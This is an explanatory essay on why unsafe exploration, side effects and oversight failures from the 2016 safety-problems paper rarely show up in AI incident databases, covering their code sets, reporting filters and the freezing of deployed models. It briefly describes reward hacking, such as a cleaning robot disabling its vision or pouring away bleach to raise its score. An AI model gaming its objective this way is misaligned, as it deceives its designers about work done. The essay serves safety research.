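# Why unsafe exploration, side effects and oversight failures are rare in AI incident records

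## The 2016 list of problems and how an AI incident enters a database

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or police arresting an innocent person because face recognition software matched the wrong face. Several organisations collect records of these incidents in public databases, partly following the example of aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying much safer. Researchers then sort the incidents by kind of failure, using a fixed or growing list of labels called a code set. The person or program that assigns the labels is called the coder.

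*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which predates the AI incident databases, described five ways in which machine learning systems could cause accidents. Three of them seldom appear by name in the databases: unsafe exploration, negative side effects and failures of oversight. These failures may be rare, or they may be common but recorded under other names or not recorded at all. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing the 2016 definitions, which are narrower than the terms sound, and how a failure becomes a labelled record.

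### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used "accident" to mean a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They treated privacy, security and fairness as separate subjects. They grouped the five problems by where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

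Two of the problems start from a wrong objective. An objective function is the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. A negative side effect is damage that the system does, while pursuing its objective, to something the formula leaves out. Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase doesn't change the score, so if the route through it is even slightly quicker, the robot will probably learn to take it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot might damage, such as sockets and walls.

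A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to write. The simplest version subtracts from the robot's reward d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the room's current state, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. A robot with that penalty would also resist changes that people make, since those increase the distance too. A better version compares the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had stood still. That fixes the first problem, but standing still can also do harm, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy. A coder deciding whether to label real damage a side effect faces a similar difficulty, because the coder needs to know what the objective left out and have some view of what would have happened otherwise.

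Reward hacking is the other problem that starts from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision, and one rewarded for how much bleach it uses might pour it down the drain. Both robots increase their reward without doing the cleaning, whereas the robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box.

In the scalable oversight problem, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of checking it, but frequent checks are impractical. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking staff whether they have lost anything, but it can only ask occasionally and has to behave well between checks with limited information.

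The remaining two problems arise in learning, even when the objective is correct. A system that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) has to take some actions to find out what they do. Exploration is unsafe when trying an action causes harm. The robot may try different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in, as when the robot uses cleaning habits learned in an office on a factory floor.

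Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to grow. They noted that some of them only make sense for reinforcement learning, and that side effects are much more likely in complex environments. A system that only gives recommendations can also do less harm than one that controls machinery. By that reasoning, few recorded incidents from the years around 2016 is roughly what one would expect, and it is weak evidence about later systems that act more freely.

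### Two meanings of oversight

In the 2016 list, "oversight" refers to the problem of training a system when a thorough human judgement of its work takes too long to obtain every time. Ideally, the cleaning robot would learn from a judgement such as how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues suggested studying this as reinforcement learning in which the system sees its reward only a small fraction of the time but is judged on its performance throughout. *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), Google's blog post about the paper, explains that a system has to use human feedback efficiently because asking for it too often would be annoying.

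Human supervision in operation, by contrast, is a person's duty to watch a running system and to correct or stop it. Amodei and colleagues touch on it only in passing, when they say that machines in control of industrial processes can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. The databases deal with it routinely. For instance, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) reserves the term "driver assistance systems" mainly for cars whose driver remains responsible for supervision.

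If such a car hits a parked lorry while the driver is reading a message, supervision in operation has failed. Scalable oversight may have failed too, if the developer carefully judged too little of the car's driving during training. An investigator can establish that the driver was looking away, but a crash report is unlikely to include information about those training judgements. The term "oversight failure" covers both kinds, and most of the incidents to which people apply it seem to be operational. A search of the records for failed oversight will therefore find mainly failures by drivers and operators, and the result has very little bearing on how often scalable oversight fails.

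### Three public databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) presented it as a collective memory for an industry that kept repeating its mistakes. Members of the public or the database's editors submit reports, mostly news articles, and the editors file one or more of them under each numbered incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents. The database's leaderboard lists 902 new incidents contributed by Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, so much of the collection depends on what one person finds and has time to enter.

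The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It also covers AI hazards, which are events or conditions that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet caused harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep the incidents and hazards. The OECD gives two figures for the number kept, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

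AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become an open public-interest collection, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. The public can submit incidents through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and AIAAIC reviews them against its own criteria. According to the form, AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies where secrecy about a system played a part. The United States accounts for 46.9% of the incidents in the collection and China for 5.9%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

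All three databases depend on information that is already public. US law requires aviation accidents to be reported, but there has been no equivalent for AI in general, so AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the AIID's collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping material. If a kind of failure is scarce in both, that is much weaker evidence of its scarcity than two independent observations would be.

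### From a failure to a count

Mengesha and colleagues describe entry into a database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to exist and survive, and has to reach someone who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Because each filter works on what the previous one let through, the losses multiply. A count of one particular kind of failure needs a further step, since a coder has to give the record the right label. With some of the filters merged, the path becomes a product:

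records under the label = failures that occur × share noticed as AI-related × share reported publicly × share admitted to the database × share given the right label

Each share applies only to the failures left after the previous step. In an invented example, 10,000 failures of a certain kind occur in a year. People recognize 20% of them as AI-related, which leaves 2,000. Public reports appear on 5% of those, which leaves 100. Half of the 100 enter the database, and coders give the right label to 10% of those 50, which leaves 5 correctly labeled records.

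Quite different circumstances lead to the same 5 records, as two further invented cases show.

| Invented case | Failures | Noticed as AI-related | Reported publicly | Admitted | Rightly labelled | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common failure, heavy losses | 10,000 | 20% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Rare failure, good records | 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| Very common failure, almost invisible | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 50% | 10% | 5 |

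A researcher who sees only the last column cannot tell whether there were 20 failures or a million, because different combinations of factors can multiply to the same low count.

Nobody has measured the shares for the three neglected problems, but there is some evidence on what makes each share small. Harm is easiest to notice when it is sudden and clearly caused by a machine, as in a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a credit-scoring model marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No one there has the means to sue, no journalist covers it, and the system is eventually replaced without anyone having identified the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot,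 rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Negative side effects may often be diffuse in this way, and where they are, the first share will be low.

Public reporting over-represents large companies and the English-speaking world, a bias that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own sample of 1,901 incidents. What gets reported also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, public interest in AI brings more reports into the AIID, but incidents with familiar systems stop being news. The paper guesses that the second effect is much larger. Laws have begun to require reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these requirements are narrow and do little to make the reports public.

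The 50% for admission in the worked example is probably too high. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media are submitted to the AIID. For each submission, an editor then applies a test set out by Atherton and McGregor, which asks whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether harm or credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. The test works well for collisions but poorly for gradual damage, and it excludes most failures confined to testing.

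Labelling is the step that most disadvantages the 2016 list. Many records never receive a label for the cause of failure; in 2024 only about a quarter of the AIID's incidents had one from its main code set for technical causes. A bigger problem is that Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what went wrong in the design, while news articles mostly describe what happened to the victims. To recognise unsafe exploration, a coder has to know that the system took the harmful action in order to learn from it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors often lack such technical facts, and that some information, such as deleted logs, cannot be recovered even under compulsory reporting. Coders then rely on what they can see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive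 remarks about minorities, which the AIID attributed to "distributional bias". That label fits the remarks but explains little about how the chatbot came to make them.

Coding rules can also leave a failure uncounted. Amodei and colleagues observed that training signals that are easy to measure make side effects worse, because they omit damage that a thorough judge would have penalised. A broken vase can thus be both a side effect and a failure of scalable oversight. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* allows one primary failure mode per incident, the one closest to the harm. Under such a rule, the vase would count as a side effect, and the oversight failure behind it would not appear in the totals.

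The product leaves out errors that raise a count. The OECD monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and later articles on the same event can become a separate incident. Coders can also apply a label wrongly. If they do so for 1% of 1,000 unrelated records (another invented figure), they add 10 false cases to the 5 true ones, and most of the records under that label are then false cases. Mengesha and colleagues still regard the databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because they judge under-reporting to be so widespread. That seems right for harm in general, but the count for a single rare label is less safe to treat as a lower bound.

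Even a perfect count of failures would not show whether they are rare without a denominator, the number of uses or systems to divide by. Ten thousand failures in ten million uses is a rate of one in a thousand, but in ten billion uses it is one in a million. For most kinds of AI, the denominator is unknown or unpublished. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn against treating incident counts as safety rates, or an absence of records as an absence of incidents.

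Only the last of the four shares can be checked using the database alone, because a coder can reread the admitted records. In the first invented case, a coder with enough information who reread the 50 admitted incidents would raise the count from 5 to 50. In the second case, rereading the admitted records would leave the count at 5. Checking the other three shares requires a comparison with an outside source, such as one in which reporting is compulsory or a company's internal logs.

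## Which failure labels databases offer and how often they are used

Researchers contribute the AI Incident Database's code sets and remain responsible for them, so the sets have quite different purposes. On 5 September 2026, the database's *List of taxonomies* contained three: CSETv1, which describes harms; GMF, which describes technical causes; and MIT, which sorts incidents by type of risk. An older set, CSETv0, was not on the list, although its page was still online in August.

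None of the labels shown in these four sets is called unsafe exploration, negative side effect or scalable oversight. The three problems seldom appear by name, but coders mostly had no such label to choose. One set does have a label close to human supervision in operation, and coders applied that label to 16 of 100 incidents.

### CSETv0: three causes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced the database's first code set, which McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, announced in July 2021. For each incident, coders chose one or more causes within the AI system from a short fixed list. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gave these definitions and counts on 11 August 2026:

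| Cause | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | Coders could not settle the cause | 22 |

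The counts add up to 118 for 100 incidents because one incident can have several causes.

Specification is a broad label that covers both the robot that breaks the vase and the one that pours away bleach, so it merges side effects with reward hacking. It would probably also cover a robot that leaves dirt under the carpet because its trainers checked only the visible floor, although that is a failure of scalable oversight. Read literally, the definition even covers a car that hits a pedestrian, since no designer intended that. The 45 incidents could include many side effects or none, and no one can tell without rereading the reports.

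Unsafe exploration has no obvious place in the list. If the robot experimented by putting its wet mop into an electrical outlet, one coder might choose robustness because the robot had never encountered an outlet. Another might choose specification because people did not want the robot to do this. A later reader could not tell from either label that the robot was experimenting.

The label "assurance" comes close to meaning human supervision of a system in operation, and it applies to 16 of the 100 incidents, so it is not rare. A search of the labels for the word "oversight" would miss all 16. Coders also recorded how independently each system worked. In 36 incidents a person oversaw the system's actions, and in 31 nobody was involved. The 36 were not necessarily supervision failures, because coders recorded only that someone had the job of watching. That person may have been attentive and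 still unable to prevent the harm.

The sample is small, at about 7% of the incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the database in April 2026. CSET turned to its second code set in June 2022, so most of the 100 incidents probably happened before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. The most common applications were decision support (10 incidents), autonomous driving (9) and recommendation engines (9).

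### CSETv1: harms without causes

CSET applied its second code set to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Paeth and colleagues found CSET harm labels on 214 incidents in the database in September 2024. Two people independently coded each incident, and CSET had the results peer-reviewed, so CSET's effort is probably the most careful of the four.

CSETv1 has no field for the cause of a failure. It is based on a framework that CSET designed to identify and characterise harm, set out in *Adding structure to AI Harm*. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm needs four elements: an entity, a harm event or issue that the entity experienced, a direct link from the harm to the consequences of a system's behaviour, and an AI system. A coder therefore has to establish that the system's behaviour led to the harm but does not have to explain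 the behaviour. For the broken vase, the coder would record the damage, the robot's part in it and the robot's level of autonomy. The free-text notes are the only place to record that the objective omitted vases.

Some fields relate closely to the three problems. As of 13 July 2025, the field list in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* includes a question on whether the incident happened during a developer's test in operational conditions, where a learning system might do harm by experimenting. The question's written definition contradicts itself, because under it coders should answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions and "no" if it took place in controlled or non-operational conditions. Coders may well have understood what CSET meant, but even a correct "yes" shows only that the incident happened during a test.

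Another field takes a free-text description of the system's tools and methods. Its suggested entries include "reinforcement learning" and "continuous learning", which would help someone looking for unsafe exploration. According to the guidance, coders will probably lack the information to fill it in and should write "unclear" if so.

The field closest to side effects covers intent. Coders record whether the developer designed the system to do harm and, if so, whether the harm that occurred was the intended one. This could distinguish a weapon that hits its target from one that hits something else. It would not separate the cleaning robot from nearly every other accident, because those systems weren't designed to do harm either. Coders again capture supervision in operation only through the level of autonomy, which records whether a person could observe the system and override it in real time,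 chose whether to act on its advice, or had no part at all.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, CSET later returned to the database's incidents to study how harms come about, which can't be determined from the harm labels alone.

### GMF: tags that coders can invent

The Goals, Methods, and Failures set (GMF) is the database's main attempt to record technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor described it in a 2023 workshop paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. A coder records what the system was for, such as translation, what technology it used, and which technical failures contributed to the harm. The coder marks each tag "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and attaches the passage from the news report that supports it.

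The most used failure tags, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page on 9 July 2026, were:

| Known failures | Incidents | Potential failures | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
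| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these tags is for exploration, side effects or oversight. The database displays only the five most frequent tags in each field, so rarer tags for the three problems could exist. Since they aren't displayed, coders would have applied each of them to at most 36 incidents as a known failure and at most 15 as a potential failure.

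Unlike CSETv0, GMF began without a predefined list of tags. If no existing tag fits, a coder can create one by writing a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. Pittaras and McGregor wanted the vocabulary to develop over time and to reflect a consensus among safety researchers. The tags also had no hierarchy at first, so "generalization failure" and closely related tags were not grouped together. One such tag is "concept drift", which means that the patterns a model learned no longer hold.

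In principle, a missing tag is therefore more informative in GMF than in a fixed list. If "unsafe exploration" is missing from CSETv0, its designers left it out, whereas its absence from GMF means that no coder has yet seen an incident that seemed to call for it. The first coders were also researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise in machine learning or AI safety, and many of them would have known the 2016 paper. Its terms still did not become common tags, which is some evidence that such incidents are scarce.

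I would not put much weight on that evidence, however, because the procedure favours tags that already exist.

Coding an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the coder also had to create tags, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable tags were available. Coders also check which failures were tagged in earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, so common tags are likely to become more common. Incidents coded before a tag was created will lack it unless someone goes back to them.

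GMF allows several failure tags per incident, so a coder can record a side effect without giving up a more obvious tag. The first 41 incidents received an average of 3.78 failure tags each. Coverage is a greater limitation, since only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total, had GMF labels in September 2024.

### MIT: one subdomain holds almost everything

The MIT labels come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled from published sources. A language model assigns the labels using a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced in April 2025. Automated labelling has covered many more incidents than hand coding. On 26 July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed labels for 988 incidents, and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* puts the figure for MIT's own tracker at 1,600.

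The scheme has seven domains. The one nearest to the 2016 list, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", had 261 incidents in July 2026, behind malicious actors and misuse (283) and ahead of discrimination and toxicity (219). It has five subdomains:

| Subdomain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 8 across 7.1, 7.2, 7.4 and 7.5 |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | |
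| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 253 |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | |

The database displays counts only for the five largest subdomains overall, so the figure of 8 comes from subtracting the 253 from the domain's total. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which describes most malfunctions a journalist might report.

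The broken vase could fall under 7.1 or 7.3. The definition of 7.1 covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users because of flaws introduced during design, such as reward hacking. A robot with an incomplete objective fits that wording reasonably well. But the title of 7.1 suggests a machine with goals of its own, and a news report would probably attribute the broken vase to a malfunction, which fits 7.3. The low count for 7.1 may therefore reflect how the language model interprets the titles more than how often objectives are incomplete.

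The model must also assign each incident to a single subdomain. If a recommendation system promotes hate speech because its objective rewards only clicks, the incident fits "exposure to toxic content" as well as it fits any subdomain in domain 7. If the model assigns it to "exposure to toxic content", it isn't counted as a system failure. The word "oversight" appears only in the subdomain definition for governance failure, where it refers to regulators.

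MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot check of the automated labels. Two reviewers independently classified 10 incidents and then agreed on consensus labels, which MIT compared with the labels from eight language models. On subdomains, the models that matched the consensus less often than the reviewers had agreed with each other fell short by about one incident. That is encouraging for the scheme as a whole, but only two of the 10 incidents came from domain 7, too few to show whether a model reliably separates 7.1 from 7.3. MIT plans to relabel the full collection with an updated model and instructions, so the counts may change.

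A category's share of incidents can mislead because other categories are growing. Between 30 May 2025 and 26 July 2026, the AI Incident Database's count under 7.3 rose from 252 to 253, while its count under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose from 105 to 193. System failures became a smaller share of the labelled incidents although their number hardly changed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, in a version that includes reports from 2025, attributes 57% of that year's incidents to malicious actors. Deliberate misuse falls outside what Amodei and colleagues meant by an accident, so a fairer comparison would leave it out of the total.

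*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents taken from news, uses much the same subdomains as MIT and places 19.78% of its incidents under lack of capability or robustness, more than under any other label. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm come next at 18.16%, whereas MIT finds few cyberattacks in the AI Incident Database. The mix of incidents evidently depends on the collection, but in both, the most common label is one that could hide side effects and unsafe exploration.

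Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by coding the failure separately from the harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) did this for 499 public incidents and traced most of them to issues in how people used the systems. This suggests that the 2016 problems account for a minority of reported incidents with generative AI. The size of that minority is unclear, because outsiders can see how people used a system more easily than they can see any other part of an incident.

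### Missing labels and broad labels

The table below gives the nearest label for each problem, with the two kinds of oversight on separate rows. The counts date from July and August 2026.

| Problem | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | GMF | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exploration | None; robustness or specification at a stretch | None; the field for tests in operational conditions is nearest | None among the displayed tags | None; probably 7.3 (253) |
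| Negative side effects | Specification (45), shared with other failures | None | None among the displayed tags | None; 7.1, 7.3 or the domain of the resulting harm |
| Scalable oversight | None; specification at a stretch | None | None among the displayed tags; lack of transparency (42) is loosely related | None; 7.4 is loosely related |
| Human supervision in operation | Assurance (16) | None; autonomy level shows whether someone was watching | None among the displayed tags | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, in part |

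Where the table says "none", a count of zero carries no information. If a share p of incidents are side effects and coders label a share r of those as such, the chance that they record no side effects in 100 incidents is (1 − pr)^100, assuming the incidents are independent. The next table uses invented figures to compare a world in which side effects make up 5% of incidents with one in which they make up 0.1%.

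| Coding | Chance of zero if 5% are side effects | Chance of zero if 0.1% are | How far a zero favours "rare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label exists, coders recognise every case | 0.6% | 90% | About 150 to 1 |
| Label exists, coders recognise one case in ten | 61% | 99% | About 1.6 to 1 |
| No label exists | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

A count of zero would be strong evidence that side effects are rare if the database had a good label for them and well-informed coders. Without a label, the count could only be zero, so it is no evidence either way. Adding a label would help little if coders still lacked the facts they need to apply it, as in the middle row. CSETv1 has no label for any of the three problems, so it belongs in the bottom row. GMF is harder to place because its coders could have created the tags, but it is probably much closer to the middle row than to the top one.

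Because label 7.3 is broad, the published counts don't show how many of its 253 incidents were side effects. If one in ten were, there would be about 25, three times the number of incidents in the rest of domain 7 combined.

The database's rules may make the gaps slow to close. Under a policy for new code sets, posted on a test version of the AI Incident Database site, categories should correspond to incidents or hazards already in the collection. This is a sensible way to avoid empty categories, but it means that anyone who proposed the 2016 list as a code set would first have to find incidents that fit it.

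### From the 2016 list to real cases

Raji and Dobbe (2024) made such an attempt on a small scale in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looking for a real case from before 2020 that fitted each of the same three problems from the 2016 paper. They concluded that investigators hardly ever blame a technical malfunction alone, and that poor interactions between systems, users and other people matter more. Because they looked for examples, their work doesn't measure how often the problems occur. It could still show that they occur in practice if the cases match the definitions.

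Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal crashes as examples of unsafe exploration, one involving an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in 2018 and the other a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in 2016. Both companies used data from cars on public roads to improve their software. Raji and Dobbe count harm that arises while developers collect training examples as a form of unsafe exploration, so the Uber crash qualifies.

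The case doesn't count as unsafe exploration under the narrower definition, which requires the system to take an action in order to learn what that action does. Nothing in Raji and Dobbe's account suggests that the car would have driven differently if nobody had planned to learn from the trip. It followed its existing software, which failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and engineers could use the recordings later. Robustness is a better label for the car's error, and the safety investigators' findings concerned supervision and safety culture.

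The broader definition has some merit in the Uber case but is too broad in the Tesla case. Uber was experimenting, even if its car was not, and the people nearby bore the risk of an unfinished system whose developer needed data. If the car had updated its driving from each trip, testing would be harder to distinguish from exploration. The Tesla belonged to a customer, and Tesla collected data from the cars it had sold. If that makes an ordinary journey exploration, then so is almost any use of a product whose developer keeps the data for training, and the label no longer identifies a distinct kind of failure.

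Netflix is the example for negative side effects. The company ran a public contest, the Netflix Prize, to make its recommendations more accurate, and a class action accused it of exposing subscribers' private records in the process. This resembles a side effect because the pursuit of accuracy damaged privacy, which accuracy does not measure. However, the company decided to release the records, and no recommendation system did the damage by acting on its objective. Privacy is also not on the 2016 list.

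Raji and Dobbe deliberately widen the idea to include harms from building a system, such as low-paid data labelling and the energy used in training. They also note that a company may knowingly accept harm to others. These harms are serious, but a harm that the developer foresaw and accepted is not an accident in the 2016 sense. Screen addiction, which they mention only in passing, would have been a closer match because the content a recommendation system selects could itself cause the harm.

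The example for scalable oversight is IBM Watson's Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool for recommending cancer treatment on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe report that the tool's advice was often too general to help in practice. This is the best match of the three, because the developers wanted a system that gave good advice for real patients, could not readily judge it by that standard, and used a more accessible substitute. It is still imperfect because the obstacle was legal access to data, whereas the 2016 problem concerns the resources needed to evaluate a system often enough.

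Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt to a new cancer drug, approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Learning from four cases is a different problem from scalable oversight. They also present the project's closure as a result of this failure, but their source for the closure dates from 2017, before the drug was approved.

According to their account, no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients. It is doubtful that the case would count as an AI incident, because the AI Incident Database requires harm or credible near harm. When a customer notices that a system was poorly trained and declines to use it, the main record of the failure may be an audit of the money spent.

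## Unsafe exploration and why deployed models seldom explore

A learning system that always takes the action it currently rates best may never discover a better one. If the cleaning robot knows one route to the lift, it will keep using that route even when a shorter one exists. To find the shorter route, it has to make a choice that looks worse given what it knows. Amodei and colleagues called this exploration. Exploration is risky because the system doesn't yet understand the consequences of such choices.

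### The arithmetic of exploration

In the simplest method, the system estimates how good each available action is and usually takes the best. In a small share of its decisions, e, it tries another action instead. It then observes the result and adjusts its estimates. If it makes N decisions, and each exploratory action has a chance q of causing harm, then on average:

harmful exploratory actions = N × e × q

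Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions, 1% of them are exploratory, and 1 in 1,000 exploratory actions causes harm. The system explores 10,000 times and causes harm 10 times. A frozen model, whose weights do not change between releases, does not explore, so it causes no harm this way.

A frozen model can still cause harm through the actions it prefers, and it will keep taking them until its developer releases a new version. Suppose that the preferred action causes harm once in 50,000 decisions. Suppose also that the learner discovers an action half as dangerous during its first million decisions, adopts it from then on and cuts its exploration rate to 0.001. With these invented figures, the approximate totals are:

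| | Harm from preferred actions | Harm from exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, each million decisions | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Learner, first million | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Learner, each later million | 10 | 1 | 11 |

After two million decisions, the learner has caused 41 harms and the frozen model 40. After three million, the learner has caused fewer, 52 against 60. Freezing a model prevents harm from exploration but can preserve other sources of harm, so the scarcity of exploration accidents doesn't by itself show that deployed systems are safer.

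The figure for q is an average over very different actions. A method that picks actions at random does not distinguish between trying a new mopping pattern, which is nearly harmless, and putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, which is dangerous. Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration methods don't try to avoid dangerous actions. This matters little in a video game, where the worst outcome is lost points, but a robot helicopter may crash into the ground. They add that following one exploratory plan for a long time could be worse than making isolated random moves, since a bad plan can do more damage than a single bad action.

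A little prior knowledge often helps an agent explore safely. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer.

### Putting a limit on expected harm

One way to build that caution into a learner is to give it two separate scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing damage. The designer then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves the following problem:

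maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, or average over possible outcomes, and d is the highest cost the designer will accept. If each harmful action has a cost of 1 and only exploration causes harm, the constraint becomes N × e × q ≤ d. With the earlier figures, a limit of 1 harmful action per million decisions means e can be at most 0.001.

The formula is hard to apply because the designer has to define damage and find a way to measure it. If the measure leaves out vases, the side-effects problem returns. The designer also has to know or estimate q before the system explores. If the true chance of harm is 1 in 100 instead of the assumed 1 in 1,000, the learner causes 10 harms instead of 1.

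Estimating q, the chance of harm, by trial is circular because the trials are themselves exploration. Being 95% confident that q is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 harmless trials in a row, since a system with q at exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete that many without harm about 5% of the time. An average can also hide a rare disaster, because a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 units of harm has the same expected harm as a certainty of 1 unit. Some methods therefore limit the probability of a very bad outcome instead.

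In practice, designers can often avoid the calculation. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter with a fixed rule that overrides the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the aircraft gets too close to the ground. Designers can also let a quadcopter explore only at a height from which a person or a second controller has time to rescue it. These precautions work well when there are few ways to fail and the designer knows them all, but a system running a power grid could fail in too many ways to list. A person could approve each risky action instead, but this runs into the scalable oversight problem, because the system may explore too often or too fast for anyone to judge.

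Simulation avoids most of this difficulty because a system can crash a simulated helicopter thousands of times before anyone flies a real one. Much of the exploration behind current AI systems therefore happens in laboratory training, where mistakes seldom affect the public.

### Why most deployed models are frozen

Language models answer users with weights that the developer fixed beforehand. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the others, and training adjusts them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers do this in large blocks before deployment, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. One reason developers don't update the weights continuously is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers first observed this in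 tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

Reliability is another reason deployed models seldom explore. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an architect of the company's open AI work, says that developers rely on static weights to build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users, which would raise security and consistency problems. It would also be harder to test, because the version in use would soon differ from the version that passed the tests.

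The same reasoning applies even more strongly to software that recognises images or drives cars. Developers usually collect data from deployed systems, train a new version away from the road or the clinic, test it and then release it. A car that tried an unfamiliar manoeuvre at a junction to see what happened would put lives at risk for a small amount of information.

Freezing means laboratories are "throwing away the most valuable data", according to the subtitle of Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The essay also explains why agents seldom practise on real websites. A developer can run a thousand agents on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers therefore build imitations of common applications, which takes a lot of work. Here, the website owners' defences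 help keep exploration out of public view.

In most deployed models, exploration that changes the weights is rare because the developer has switched it off. This is better evidence of rarity than a low count in an incident database, since it is based on how the systems work and doesn't depend on anyone reporting an accident. It doesn't apply to systems that keep learning while in use.

### Systems that learn in use

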